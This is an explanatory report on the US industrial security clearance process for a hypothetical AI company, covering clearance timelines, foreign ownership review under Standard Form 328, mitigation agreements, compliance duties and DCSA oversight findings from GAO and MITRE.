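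According to GAO, the agency spent $163.2 million on industrial security in fiscal year 2025, up from $102.8 million two years earlier, and increased its industrial security staff by 19 per cent that year. But 42 of the 76 extra posts were at headquarters, partly to support a new legal duty to vet more companies, so the increase may not shorten the facility clearance queue much.

### The shortest route for a first-time startup

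Suppose Alder's three required managers have never held clearances, its paperwork passes the first time, and DCSA finds no foreign influence to resolve. If Alder files the investigation requests on Day 45 and each manager's case then takes the average time, the total is about eight months for Secret and nine and a half for Top Secret.

| Step | Secret (days) | Top Secret (days) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Welcome email to filing of investigation requests | 45 | 45 |
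| Starting the managers' cases | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Decision on the managers | 117 | 126 |
| **Total** | **242** | **288** |

The estimate could be about three weeks too long, because DCSA's time for starting a case may overlap with the 45 days. Alder could also save time by filing early. But even if the paperwork took no time, the average personnel clearance would still take 197 or 243 days. The minimum time for a company like this therefore depends on the investigation of its managers and, above all, the decision that follows.

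The estimate is more likely to be too short than too long, because it leaves out the time the Army spends preparing its sponsorship request and any delay from rejected packages. It also uses the average time for one applicant, while Alder has to wait for the slowest of three. A startup can reduce the risk of a slow applicant by hiring a security officer who already holds a clearance at the right level and giving that person both security posts. It is unlikely to replace its chief executive to save a few months, so unless DCSA grants an interim clearance, it has to wait for the chief executive's clearance.

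### MITRE's study and the proposed remedies

MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025) is the most detailed recent account of companies' difficulties. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, did the study under a government contract. Between July and November 2025, it asked industry how security rules affect defence contracts, using interviews, questionnaires and focus groups. It sorted the answers into themes and checked the reported problems against existing law and policy.

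MITRE's researchers dealt with 105 organisations, so MITRE overstates its sample when it describes its findings as based on the experiences of 6,734 companies. The other 6,629 are companies that 35 of those organisations, security service providers or industry councils, said they represented. Only five of the 105 were nontraditional defence contractors, the category closest to an AI startup, although 28 small defence businesses also took part. The study is good evidence of what people in the industry find difficult, but weak evidence of how often a new technology company has each problem.

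Interviewees said that DCSA had shut out innovative technology companies. They complained of a "checklist mentality", confusing terms, manual processing and guidance that varied between regional offices. When a company reported a change in its circumstances, DCSA's computer system could block the company from making further submissions for long periods. Contracting agencies were often unwilling to sponsor companies or did not know how, and they rarely supplied the contract's security specification while companies were still bidding. MITRE concluded that most of the problems came from the way officials interpreted, ordered and carried out existing requirements, and few came from gaps in law or basic policy.

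Several of MITRE's recommendations would speed up the paperwork. It wants DCSA to check packages automatically and to support tools that help companies prepare their packages, such as TurboFCL, a prototype from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. It also recommends updating the orientation handbook and preparing security specifications by the time an agency invites bids. For Alder, these changes could prevent a rejected package or let the Army file its request sooner after the award, but they would not shorten the chief executive's investigation.

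Another MITRE recommendation is to require a full new background investigation only after a five-year break in service, so the founder who left the Air Force three years ago might avoid one. This would not help a founder who has never held a clearance. MITRE also wants companies that enter the programme to have a fourth cleared manager, responsible for the security of classified computer systems. There is a good case for that at an AI company, but it would add another person whose clearance could delay the rest.

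Dealing with foreign investment can take longer than any of these steps. MITRE reports that the review and the measures to reduce foreign influence commonly take 40 weeks or more, longer than the average Top Secret clearance.

The Defense Department plans to deal with MITRE's recommendations in groups, alongside GAO's. Its representative told the March 2026 meeting that offering companies shared classified premises and systems as a service might address 70 per cent of the recommendations. That would help a company with nowhere to do classified work, but its managers would still need clearances.

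In its strategic plan of June 2026, DCSA (2026) aims to work much faster, vetting companies, including for foreign influence, within 14 days of receiving a package in 90 per cent of cases and within 30 days in the rest. The plan relies on a new computer system that DCSA intends to have fully running by September 2027, although Jones reports that GAO places the facility clearance part in the following fiscal year. DCSA does not say in the plan whether the 14 days include investigating managers. They could hardly do so for a startup like Alder, because first-time Secret clearances average 197 days.

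## How do foreign investors affect an AI company's eligibility?

Foreign investment does not bar a company from the NISP. The government's stated policy is to allow it, provided that foreign owners cannot use it to reach classified information. But if DCSA finds that Alder is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), Alder cannot get a clearance until it has put in place protective measures that satisfy DCSA. A company that already holds a clearance can usually keep it while negotiating those measures in good faith, as long as nothing suggests that classified information is at risk.

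### What counts as foreign ownership, control or influence

Under § 117.11 in the eCFR, a US company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide issues affecting its management or operations in a way that could result in unauthorised access to classified information or harm the company's performance of a classified contract. The foreign interest need not have used this power. It may hold it through shares, a contract or other means, including an ability to influence the election of even one board member.

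The definition sets no minimum shareholding. A foreign fund with 4 per cent of Alder and a veto over its budget could worry DCSA more than one with 10 per cent and no voting rights.

A contract rule that the Defense Department proposed in the Federal Register (2026) defines a "foreign interest" to include any business organised under foreign law and any person who is not a US citizen or national. Under that definition, a private Japanese investor counts as a foreign interest, and so does a founder with a green card. One clause of § 117.11 refers to power held by a "foreign government", which could be read to exclude private investors, but the matching rule for agencies, the eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, uses "foreign interest" at the same point.

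DCSA weighs these factors together:

- any record of economic or government espionage against US targets;
- any enforcement action for transferring technology without authorisation;
- the record of compliance with US laws, regulations and contracts;
- the type and sensitivity of the information the company would see;
- the source, nature and extent of the foreign interest, including whether it is a majority or minority holding at each level of ownership;
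- security and information-sharing agreements between the United States and the other country;
- full or partial ownership or control by a foreign government;
- anything else that shows foreign interests could control or influence the company.

The factors cover the investor and its government as well as the company. Two AI labs, each with a foreign shareholder holding 6 per cent, could therefore get different eligibility decisions if one shareholder is a Norwegian pension fund and the other is owned by a state that spies on American industry.

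### Standard Form 328

Alder must disclose its foreign ties on Standard Form 328, one of the papers due by Day 20. According to Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *DCSA Releases Updated Standard Form 328, Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests*, the current edition took effect on 12 May 2025. The Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025) contains nine questions, and a company must answer yes if:

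1. a foreign person directly or indirectly owns 5 per cent or more of any class of its shares, or of the total capital committed to it;
2. it owns 10 per cent or more of a foreign business;
3. a foreign person sits on its governing body or holds a management position;
4. a foreign person has the power to control the choice of its board members or managers, or any of its decisions;
5. it has any contract, agreement or arrangement with a foreign person;
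6. it owes any debt or other obligation to a foreign person;
7. in its last fiscal year, it got 5 per cent or more of its revenue or net income from one foreign person, or 15 per cent or more from all foreign persons together;
8. any of its managers also hold positions with foreign persons, or act as their consultants or representatives;
9. anything else indicates that a foreign person could influence it in a way that exposes government information or harms its government contracts.

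The threshold fell from 30 to 15 per cent in 2025, according to Holland & Knight's security clearance podcast *Are We All Clear?* (2025). Many AI developers that sell subscriptions around the world will reach the new threshold.

A company that answers yes must supply details, and DCSA then judges how much they matter, so a yes does not mean that the company is under FOCI. Almost any AI developer would answer yes to question 5, because the question has no minimum and covers suppliers, resellers, technology-sharing agreements and visa sponsorships. A company with many small foreign dealings can give totals by country if those dealings are unrelated to defence or nuclear work and make up less than 5 per cent of its gross income. It must still name every foreign supplier whose products it uses in government contracts, and every foreign person who provides services such as recruitment, legal advice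 or information technology.

The instructions also require companies to identify who controls their immediate owners and lenders. A loan from a US bank counts as foreign debt if a foreign person controls the bank. Alder must report its investors' voting rights separately from their share of the equity. If a foreign lender can convert its loan into shares, Alder must calculate what percentage of the company the lender would then own.

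The government estimates on the form that an average response takes 100 minutes. Companies told MITRE that the current edition takes between 3 and 300 hours, with an average of 138. The gap is partly due to how many questions a company answers with "yes". Venture-backed startups have particular difficulty because venture capital firms don't usually disclose who has invested in their funds. One company gave DCSA ownership tables showing stakes as small as 1 per cent, and DCSA asked for more information.

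### Foreign money in frontier AI developers

The largest AI developers have raised so much money from abroad that they cannot avoid these questions. The Japanese group SoftBank said in December 2025 that it held about 11 per cent of OpenAI, more than twice the threshold in question 1. When Anthropic announced its September 2025 funding round, it listed two state-owned investors, Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority, but did not disclose the size of their stakes or the rights attached to them.

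Such announcements are not enough to tell whether a developer is under FOCI. DCSA would want the shareholder agreements, which show whether an investor can appoint a director, block a decision or demand information.

A deal may also need approval from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury. CFIUS reviews transactions that could give foreigners control of a US business, along with some smaller investments. If the business needs access to classified information, DCSA conducts its own review in parallel, with different time limits and considerations. CFIUS approval therefore does not resolve DCSA's concerns about FOCI. If DCSA and the parties cannot agree on protective measures, DCSA can recommend that CFIUS open a full investigation.

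### How DCSA can limit an investor's power

When the concern is a loan, a contract or foreign income, DCSA can ask the company to deal with that tie directly. Alder might repay the loan, renegotiate the contract or find more US customers. It could also show that it would survive without the foreign money, or separate the unit doing classified work from the rest of the company.

For foreign ownership, § 117.11 lists five main remedies, which DCSA may combine.

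| Remedy | When DCSA may use it | Who joins the board | What the foreign investor loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The investor cannot elect a director and has no other right to be represented on the board | Nobody | Any access to classified information, and any position from which it could influence classified work |
| Security control agreement | The investor has a right to be represented on the board but does not effectively own or control the company | At least one outside director | Any access to classified information; it keeps its place on the board |
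| Special security agreement | The investor effectively owns or controls the company | Outside directors | Any board majority and unauthorised access to classified information; it keeps a direct voice in the business |
| Proxy agreement | The investor effectively owns or controls the company | Proxy holders | Its votes; it keeps legal title to its shares |
| Voting trust | The investor effectively owns or controls the company | Trustees | Its votes and legal title; it keeps the financial benefit |

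A board resolution is the least burdensome remedy for the investor. Alder's board would name the foreign shareholder, describe its shares and certify that the shareholder does not need classified information and can be kept from accessing it. The board would confirm every year that the arrangement still works. Interviewees told MITRE they expected board resolutions to be the most common remedy in 2026.

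Under the other four remedies, outside directors, proxy holders or trustees sit on the company's board. They must be US citizens living in the United States, hold clearances at the same level as the company's, and have had no previous involvement with the company or the foreign owner. They form a government security committee with the directors who are cleared company officers. The facility security officer advises the committee, and the committee's chair must agree to any change of security officer. The chair reports to DCSA each year, and DCSA meets the committee at least annually.

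A foreign parent can still argue for its commercial strategy in the boardroom under a special security agreement. Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, the proxy holders or trustees cast the parent's votes and manage the company independently. The parent may keep the right to approve a few major steps, such as a merger, a sale of substantial assets or a bankruptcy filing. The company must also be able to stay in business without depending on its parent, which could be difficult for an AI developer that trains its models in the parent's data centres.

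DCSA can require further plans, and the remedy is not final until DCSA approves them. An electronic communications plan separates the company's networks from the investor's, while an affiliated operations plan controls any services they share. A technology control plan limits what employees who are not US citizens can access, with measures such as special badges, escorts and separate work areas. This plan could disrupt an AI lab with many foreign researchers more than a new director would.

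These arrangements are rare. A specialist told MITRE that about 3 per cent of the programme's 10,000 cleared entities operate under FOCI measures, which would be roughly 300.

### Access to the most protected categories

A special security agreement is enough for Secret work, but not for proscribed information. Proscribed information includes Top Secret information, SCI, Restricted Data, communications security information (such as encryption keys), and information in special access programmes, which impose extra controls on particular projects. Before a company under a special security agreement can see any of it, DCSA must generally make a national interest determination, which is a finding that the access is consistent with US national security interests. DCSA's guidance exempts some companies for some categories.

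Three of the categories belong to other agencies, which must agree to the finding: the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for SCI, the Department of Energy for Restricted Data, and the National Security Agency for communications security. Under the eCFR's rules for agencies, each has 30 days to reply. An agency that asks for more information must send updates every 30 days, but it has no final deadline. If an agency refuses, the company cannot have access to that agency's category, but the other categories are not affected.

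A company under a proxy agreement or voting trust doesn't need such a finding, because those arrangements don't restrict which classified information it can see. A foreign owner that wants its AI subsidiary to work for intelligence agencies therefore has a reason to give up its voting rights, even if a special security agreement would satisfy DCSA for Secret work.

### A limited clearance without protective measures

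In exceptional cases, DCSA can grant a limited facility clearance to a company that is unable or unwilling to take any of these steps. The clearance covers a single, narrowly defined contract, agreement or circumstance, and ends when the company no longer needs the access it provides.

The contracting agency must request a limited clearance, tell DCSA that access is essential to the work and that there is a compelling need, and accept the risk of leaving the foreign influence in place. The United States should have an industrial security agreement with the investor's country, although DCSA can waive this in "extraordinary circumstances". The company's managers, apart from its facility security officer, may be citizens of the investor's country if its government vouches for them. The limits on access apply to all employees, including Americans.

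A company that needs proscribed information cannot use this route if a foreign government owns or controls the company. Section 117.11 sets no percentage for "ownership or control", so it is unclear whether a sovereign fund's small stake would count.

An ally can sponsor a limited clearance too. If Britain's defence ministry wanted to share British classified information with the US subsidiary of a British AI company, it could request a clearance for only that information. Separately, the Department of Homeland Security can use its critical infrastructure programme to propose measures for a company under FOCI to the other cognizant security agencies. For this option, the classified information must be releasable to the investor's country and include no nuclear information covered by the Atomic Energy Act. If the agencies disagree, the Secretary of Homeland Security can take the matter to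 the President's national security adviser.

### Hypothetical: a lab with a 6 per cent sovereign fund investor

Suppose Alder had revenue of $500 million last year, and the Army has sponsored it for a Secret clearance. A foreign state's investment fund holds 6 per cent of its shares. The fund cannot elect a director or veto any decision, but it may send an observer to board meetings. Alder's other foreign ties are a convertible loan and overseas sales.

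| Foreign tie | Answer on Standard Form 328 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The fund's 6 per cent stake | Question 1: yes | The threshold is 5 per cent |
| The fund's board observer | Question 3: probably no; question 5: yes | An observer is not a board member, but the fund's right to send one comes from an agreement |
| A $200 million loan from a Japanese bank, convertible into 3 per cent of Alder | Question 6: yes | Any foreign debt counts |
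| $30 million in sales to a German carmaker | Question 7a: yes | This is 6 per cent of revenue, and the threshold is 5 per cent |
| $110 million in sales to all foreign customers | Question 7b: yes | This is 22 per cent of revenue, and the threshold is 15 per cent |

The sales are probably Alder's smallest problem, because they would have fallen below the old 30 per cent threshold and Alder could survive losing the carmaker's business. The risk from the loan depends on its terms. Conversion into 3 per cent of the shares would be unlikely to let the bank elect a director, but a clause letting it take over operations after a default would give it the kind of power § 117.11 describes. DCSA could insist that Alder renegotiate that clause.

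Because the fund cannot elect a director, a board resolution is the natural remedy for its stake, though the fund's observer complicates this. Section 117.11 has no rule on observers, but under the rules for agencies, the resolution must certify that Alder will not let the shareholder's representatives hold positions from which they might influence its classified work. DCSA might accept an observer who sits silently through commercial business but object to one who receives every board paper and speaks on strategy. Alder could offer to exclude the observer from all discussion of government work, or ask the fund to give up its right to an observer. DCSA would also consider which government owns the fund, and might want stronger measures for some countries.

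If the fund replaced its observer with a director, Alder would probably need a security control agreement and at least one outside director. If the fund bought 55 per cent of Alder, the company would need either a special security agreement, which would let the fund hold a minority of board seats, or a proxy agreement or voting trust, which would remove the fund's votes. Either option would be enough for the Army's Secret document. If the Army later wanted Alder to read Top Secret files, a special security agreement would generally require the national interest determination as well.

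### When a trust elects most of the board

Some AI developers give a trust the power to elect directors so that investors cannot put profit ahead of the company's mission. Section 117.11 has no special rule for this structure, so DCSA would have to apply the ordinary test of who has power over the company.

Suppose Alder has seven directors. A trust elects four, the founders elect two, and a foreign investor with 15 per cent of the equity elects one. The trust is good evidence that the investor does not control Alder, because the investor could not elect a majority of the board however many shares it bought. But the test also covers the power to influence the election of a single director, which the investor has. A security control agreement would therefore suit Alder better than a board resolution.

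DCSA would then need to know who controls the trust. If a trust holds a foreign interest of 5 per cent or more, Alder must use Standard Form 328 to identify the trustees, the beneficiaries and the people who created the trust. It must also show the chains of ownership and control separately if they differ. The trustees' citizenship would matter because a foreign trustee with a say in electing four directors could have more influence than a foreign shareholder. The rules on appointing and removing trustees would matter too. If a group of investors could vote to dissolve the trust or rewrite its powers, DCSA would have to consider how many of those votes foreign investors held.

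The trustees might also count as key management personnel, and so need clearances or a formal exclusion.

In a voting trust under § 117.11, the foreign owner transfers its shares to cleared trustees whom the government has approved. A company's own mission trust meets none of those conditions, so it is not a voting trust, and Alder could not offer it to DCSA as a ready-made remedy.

### How long the review takes

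Companies told MITRE that final approval comes an average of 40 weeks after they submit Standard Form 328. If Alder submitted the form on Day 20 and its review took the average time, the review would finish on Day 300. Its managers could expect their Secret clearances about two months earlier, based on the estimate of 242 days for a first-time startup.

Some cases take much longer. Three interviewees reported waits of about two years, with no request for further information until a year after they applied. Others said that a new company with FOCI can take up to three years to get a facility clearance. DCSA can agree to interim measures so that work can start, but companies said they then waited between several months and more than two years for DCSA to sign the final agreement. The interim measures are often stricter than the final ones. One company could not obtain commercial technology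 from its own parent, and its delivery to the military slipped by over a year.

MITRE's findings on foreign influence come from 21 companies and individuals, including 11 companies already operating under FOCI measures. These companies are likely to have complicated foreign ownership, so the 40-week figure may be a poor guide for a startup with one passive foreign shareholder. The figure also comes from the companies' own accounts rather than DCSA's records. Still, it makes the agency's new target of vetting most companies within 14 days look very ambitious.

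The interviewees did not consistently see FOCI as a primary barrier to government work. MITRE recommends speeding up the process without weakening the requirements. It wants DCSA to train its staff in venture capital ownership and keep a register of trusted venture capital firms. It also calls for a study of whether the remedies reduce risk enough to justify their cost, because nobody has used DCSA's data to find out.

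Interviewees said that some contracting officials treat any foreign ownership as a risk, even after DCSA has approved the company's safeguards. Some bidding documents have a checkbox for foreign ownership but no space to mention those safeguards. One agency's approval also does not always satisfy another. Intelligence agencies had already cleared one company with foreign ties, but DCSA repeatedly rejected its submissions, taking a year each time, while Defense Department customers waited to give it classified work.

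### Section 847 and unclassified contracts

Section 847 of the 2020 defence authorisation act extends foreign-ownership review to companies that may never see classified information. The Defense Department's internal policy for implementing it took effect on 13 May 2024 (Department of Defense, 2024). But the contract rule that would bind companies was still a proposal when public comments closed on 6 July 2026. Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026) anticipated a final version later that year.

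Under the proposal in the Federal Register, a Defense Department contracting officer could not award, modify or extend a contract worth more than $5 million unless DCSA's system showed the company as eligible. Bidders would submit Standard Form 328. If the department found a foreign-ownership risk that safeguards could reduce, the winner would have to accept those safeguards at the time of award and put them in place within 90 days. The same rules would apply to subcontracts above $5 million.

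Commercial products and services would be exempt unless a senior official decided that the contract posed a potential risk because of sensitive data, systems or processes. The department had not yet chosen the official. An $8 million subscription to Alder's standard chatbot would be exempt by default, but the official could well decide that a chatbot handling Army personnel records was too sensitive to exempt. A model that Alder built specially for the Army might not count as a commercial product. Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders* reports complaints from procurement lawyers and industry groups that the exemption is unclear.

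Passing this review would not give Alder a facility clearance. The proposed clause expressly covers contractors that neither hold a clearance nor are in the process of getting one. For these contractors, it expands the definition of FOCI to include risks to sensitive unclassified data.

The department estimates that the rule could affect 37,740 companies, about three times the number of facilities DCSA now oversees. It got this figure by taking the 3,774 companies that win such contracts, assuming two bidders for each award, and multiplying by five to account for subcontractors. The estimate probably includes too many subcontractors, because few prime contractors are likely to have five with subcontracts above $5 million. But it leaves out every commercial contract that the senior official might bring under the rule.

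Even a much smaller number would strain DCSA. Companies told MITRE that they expect the new reviews to overwhelm the agency and slow its service to those already cleared. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Defense Contractors Must Disclose Thy Owner*, early commenters called the 90-day limit unrealistic, given how long a review already takes. For a new contract, though, most of that review would have to happen before the award, and so before the 90 days start. If the review were slow, Alder would be more likely to lose the contract than to miss the deadline.

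## What must a cleared company do, and how can it lose its clearance?

For as long as Alder holds its clearance, it must run a security programme that meets the NISPOM. How much work this takes depends largely on where the classified material is. If Alder's engineers read the Army's document only at an Army building, the company still needs security officials, an insider threat programme, training, a reporting system and an annual self-inspection. If it keeps the document in San Francisco, it must also control how staff store, copy and destroy it. If it processes classified information on its own computers, it must follow a further set of rules.

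### The three security officials

Alder's chief executive, as senior management official, is accountable for the whole programme. Under § 117.7 in the eCFR, the chief executive must ensure the company has a system of security controls, stay fully informed about its classified operations, and consider classified threat reports when making decisions. The chief executive can delegate the daily work but not the accountability. *The NISPOM Rule*, DCSA's summary of the regulation, highlights this official's additional responsibilities.

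The chief executive appoints the other two officials in writing. The facility security officer directs the measures that protect classified information and must complete training within six months of taking the post. The insider threat program senior official sets up and runs the insider threat program and must make the facility security officer an integral part of it. A corporate group can share one insider threat official, but each cleared company in the group must appoint that person separately.

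A company's security often depends on how seriously its security staff take the job. In seven of the 12 focus groups GAO held with DCSA's regional staff, participants named the quality and dedication of a company's security staff as a key risk factor. One participant described an owner who was also the facility security officer and who said, "I don't have time for this. I'm an engineer." A technical founder who takes the post to save a salary could also have too little time for it.

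### The insider threat programme

Every cleared company must gather and combine information suggesting that someone with authorised access might misuse that access. At Alder, human resources might know that an engineer has a grievance, building staff that he comes in at night, and the IT team that he has copied thousands of files. Each fact could be innocent on its own, so the insider threat official needs to see all three. Those who run the insider threat programme must also learn the relevant privacy and civil liberties law, and the consequences of misusing the records they collect.

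DCSA's *Industrial Security Letter* (2026) gives guidance on insider threats, but such letters only clarify existing requirements and do not have the force of law.

Small companies can find the requirement awkward. In six of GAO's focus groups, participants said that many companies do not run these programmes effectively. One inspector asked a company with five employees about its programme and was told, "we look at each other and that's it." A large AI developer has enough people and data for a real programme, but the rule requires awareness training only for cleared employees, which could leave out most of the staff who can copy its model weights.

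### Training

Alder must brief each cleared employee before they see anything classified. Under § 117.12 in the eCFR, the briefing covers foreign intelligence and insider threats, the classification system, the employee's reporting duties and the security procedures for the job. Employees who will use classified computer systems also need cybersecurity training. Alder must repeat the security training every 12 months, keep records of who took part, and debrief employees when they leave or no longer need access.

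DCSA provides training for industry, so a startup doesn't have to write its own courses. GAO reports that contractor staff completed NISP-related courses 338,136 times in fiscal year 2025.

### Reports to the FBI and DCSA

A cleared company must tell the government about events that could endanger classified information or affect its eligibility for a clearance. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements* directs reports of possible espionage, sabotage, terrorism or subversion to the nearest FBI field office, and most other reports to DCSA.

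| Event at Alder | Report |
|---|---|
| A stranger offers an engineer money for details of the Army job | To the FBI in writing, with a copy to DCSA |
| Police arrest a cleared engineer for fraud | To DCSA, as adverse information |
| A cleared engineer resigns or changes citizenship | To DCSA |
| A foreign company opens talks that could reasonably lead to its controlling Alder | To DCSA in writing, without waiting for a deal |
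| Someone pastes a Secret paragraph into an ordinary email | To DCSA promptly, once Alder's preliminary inquiry confirms the incident |
| Hackers break into a classified computer system at Alder | To DCSA immediately, with a description of the method and a sample of any malicious software that Alder has isolated |
| Alder doubts that a subcontractor can protect classified information | To DCSA |

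Alder must report adverse information about a cleared employee even after the employee has left, but it must not pass on rumours. The regulation cites a 1967 federal appeals court decision, *Becker v. Philco*, as authority that a contractor may not be liable for defamation over reports the government requires it to make.

Cleared employees also have to report some of their own activities. The Federal Register (2020) notice that turned the NISPOM into a regulation gives foreign travel and foreign contacts as examples. AI researchers often work with colleagues abroad and attend conferences there, so cleared staff at an AI company may have a lot to report.

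The company itself must report changes of ownership, name, address or key management personnel, and any material change in its answers on Standard Form 328. A fast-growing AI developer could have several such changes in a year. Industry representatives told GAO that DCSA can take a year to approve a change, and that its computer system accepts only one at a time. If Alder raised money twice and replaced its chief executive within 12 months, DCSA's records could be out of date for much longer than a year.

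When classified information may have leaked, Alder must investigate at once. After its initial report, it must send a final one that names whoever was primarily responsible and describes the corrective action and any discipline. The company must also have graduated penalties for employees who break the rules, and track violations to spot repeated carelessness.

A break-in on an unclassified network may also be reportable, depending on Alder's contracts. If the Defense Department needs to investigate a reportable incident, Alder must give the department's staff access to the relevant equipment and information on request. This duty covers only access needed to determine whether the attackers took information created by or for the department and, if so, which information. It may therefore not cover an investigation of stolen model weights.

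### Creating and marking classified information

An Alder engineer who summarises the Army's Secret document creates another classified document. Only an authorised government official can make the original decision to classify information, but the engineer must carry that decision into the summary. This is called derivative classification. Under the eCFR's marking rules, the summary must show its classification level, which portions are classified, who classified it, the sources and how long the protection lasts. The engineer might have to mark documents this way even if Alder stores no classified material, for example when writing notes at the Army building. Employees who do derivative classification need training at least every two years, and Alder must suspend the authority of anyone who misses it.

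If Alder thinks the Army has classified something wrongly, it can ask for a correction and then make a formal written challenge. If it receives no written answer within 60 days, it must ask DCSA for help. After 120 days without a response, it can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Alder must keep protecting the information in the meantime, and the government may not punish it for making the challenge.

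Alder might also discover something sensitive outside its classified work. Suppose its safety team finds that a commercial model can explain how to defeat an Army jamming system. If Alder believes the explanation may need classification, it must protect the explanation as if it were already classified and submit it to the interested agency for a decision. However dangerous the information is, the agency can classify it only if it is owned or controlled by the government, or was produced by or for the government. The Department of Energy, however, may classify some nuclear weapons information even when a private party generated it.

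Classified information remains classified after someone publishes it without authority, and a cleared company must notify its security agency if an employee downloads it. An AI developer that collects training data from the web could pick up leaked classified documents without anyone choosing to download them. Section 117.13 doesn't mention automated collection, so Alder would be wise to ask DCSA how the rule applies before its crawler collects any.

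### Visitors and subcontractors

Before showing classified information to a visitor, Alder must confirm the visitor's identity, clearance and need to know. The person disclosing the information decides whether the visitor needs it, usually based on a contract between the two organisations. When Alder's engineers visit the Army, they follow the Army's procedures, but Alder remains responsible for overseeing those on long-term visits. To host a classified conference, Alder would need a government agency to approve the location, attendees and security arrangements.

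Alder may share classified information with a cleared subcontractor only as far as the work requires. It must give the subcontractor a contract security classification specification and, if it will transfer classified material, make sure DCSA has approved the subcontractor's storage. The subcontractor must report any sign that Alder cannot protect classified information. If DCSA finds marginal or unsatisfactory conditions at the subcontractor, Alder will be notified and must follow instructions on protecting the material.

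### The annual self-inspection

Alder must inspect its own security programme at least once a year. Under the eCFR, the inspection must cover Alder's classified activities, its insider threat programme and a sample of any derivative classification its staff have done. The company must write a formal report on the problems it found and how it resolved them, and keep the report until DCSA finishes its next review. The chief executive then certifies in writing that Alder has carried out the inspection, briefed the other key managers and taken appropriate corrective action.

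Because DCSA cannot visit every company each year, it relies heavily on companies' self-inspections. Participants in six of GAO's focus groups said that inadequate or incomplete self-inspections usually indicate other security problems. Some complained that companies had "pencil whipped" the inspections, ticking the boxes without really looking.

### What a company may say in public

Alder may not use its clearance for advertising or promotion, but it can announce that it has won a classified contract. It can also describe the subject in general terms and say whether the contract will require it to hire or dismiss staff, unless the Army specifically prohibits this. It can usually disclose the total value, but not if the amount would reveal the level of effort in a sensitive research area or the size of certain classified weapons stocks.

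Alder needs approval before publishing most other unclassified details of the contract. The rule covers brochures, sales literature and reports to shareholders, so Alder's engineers, marketing staff and investor relations staff all need to know about it.

### Extra duties for companies that keep classified material

If Alder stores classified documents, someone must check at the end of each working day that staff have locked them away. Alder must also have a system to deter and detect people bringing classified material in or taking it out without permission. It must post notices at the relevant entrances and exits warning that staff may inspect belongings, and plan how to protect the material in an emergency.

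DCSA must approve an alarm before a company installs it as supplemental protection for Secret or Top Secret material. Secret-cleared staff at a monitoring station watch for alarm signals, and a response team investigates them.

Top Secret material needs closer tracking. Unless DCSA directs otherwise, Alder must appoint officials to control it, take an annual inventory, number each item and record transfers. Two authorised people must take part in destroying it.

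When a contract ends, Alder must return classified material that the government supplied or is entitled to receive. It may keep copies for two years unless the Army objects. After that it needs permission to keep them, so it cannot build a permanent library of classified examples for training future models.

A company that processes classified information on computers at its own site must appoint a fourth official, the information system security manager. The manager must be cleared for the highest level of information on the systems and have enough technical skill for the systems' complexity. The manager oversees security controls, user training and inspections at least every 12 months, and certifies to DCSA that the controls work.

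Under § 117.18 in the eCFR, the company must monitor users' activity and have a plan for containing classified information that reaches the wrong system. It must also identify changes that affect security and may require new government authorisation. This could slow an AI developer down. Alder might update its commercial model every few weeks, but installing a new version on the Secret system could add software or connections that DCSA's specialists need to assess first.

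### The cost of compliance

Jones's *NISPOM in 2026* gives the Defense Department's fiscal year 2026 prices for government-paid personnel investigations as $735 for a Secret clearance and $6,240 for a Top Secret clearance, both 10 per cent higher than the year before. Investigating ten Alder engineers would therefore have cost the Army $7,350 for Secret clearances or $62,400 for Top Secret, which is a good reason not to ask for Top Secret clearances when Secret ones would do.

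The company's own costs depend on its size and on what classified material it keeps. For a startup that holds none, most of the cost is likely to be staff time, including keeping Standard Form 328 up to date. Classified storage and computer systems add costs for equipment and specialist staff. Part 117 requires "adequate resources" for computer security but does not set a budget.

### DCSA's security reviews

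DCSA checks compliance through periodic security reviews, and a company must take part to keep its clearance. DCSA normally gives notice of a review, although § 117.7 also allows unannounced ones. Inspectors may interview employees privately and examine every area and container under the company's control. They can open a filing cabinet not approved for classified material if a company representative is present.

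One DCSA representative can review a small site with no classified material in a day, according to GAO. A large site may need a longer visit from a team that includes computer security specialists. Some reviews take place remotely. Controlled unclassified information has its own rules outside the NISP, but DCSA can also check how a company handles it if a classified contract requires its protection and DCSA has told the company how it will assess that protection.

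The inspectors rate the company superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. A company with one of the top three ratings exchanges letters with DCSA about any problems, within 15 days for vulnerabilities and 30 days for administrative findings. DCSA is supposed to complete a further compliance review within 120 days of a marginal rating or 30 days of an unsatisfactory one.

The Defense Department's baseline is a review every 12 months for sites that hold classified material or operate under measures to reduce foreign influence, and every 18 months for the rest. DCSA can change the interval based on risk. It scores each facility's risk using 17 indicators, and in its annual guidance, it prioritizes technologies that foreign adversaries target. Regional staff in 10 of GAO's focus groups also named critical technologies as a key factor in choosing whom to review. DCSA might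 therefore review a frontier AI developer with foreign investors more often than most companies of its size.

### What GAO found about oversight

DCSA does far fewer reviews than its own rules call for. In fiscal year 2023, 9,611 facilities were due for one and DCSA completed 3,618, or 38 per cent. GAO also quotes an agency report that puts the share at around one third. DCSA completed 4,692 reviews in 2024 and 4,634 in 2025. GAO does not state how many were due in 2025, but if the number was the same as in 2023, DCSA completed a little under half.

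GAO conducted its audit from October 2024 to April 2026, using DCSA's records, interviews with officials and the focus groups. The 12 groups met in April and May 2025 and included 80 people, about 24 per cent of DCSA's regional industrial security workforce. In each of four regions, GAO held one session for industrial security representatives, one for managers, and one for computer security specialists and counterintelligence agents together. It invited all the managers and randomly selected the others from both more and less experienced staff.

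Participants in all 12 groups said more staff would reduce risk or that shortages kept DCSA from meeting its requirements. In 11 groups, participants generally preferred more staff to a better computer system when GAO asked them to choose. Employees have an interest in asking for more colleagues, and GAO could attribute a theme to a group even if only one participant raised it. But the low number of completed reviews supports their complaint. DCSA's leaders also told the Pentagon in 2023 that they had resources for only 25 to 30 per cent of the required oversight.

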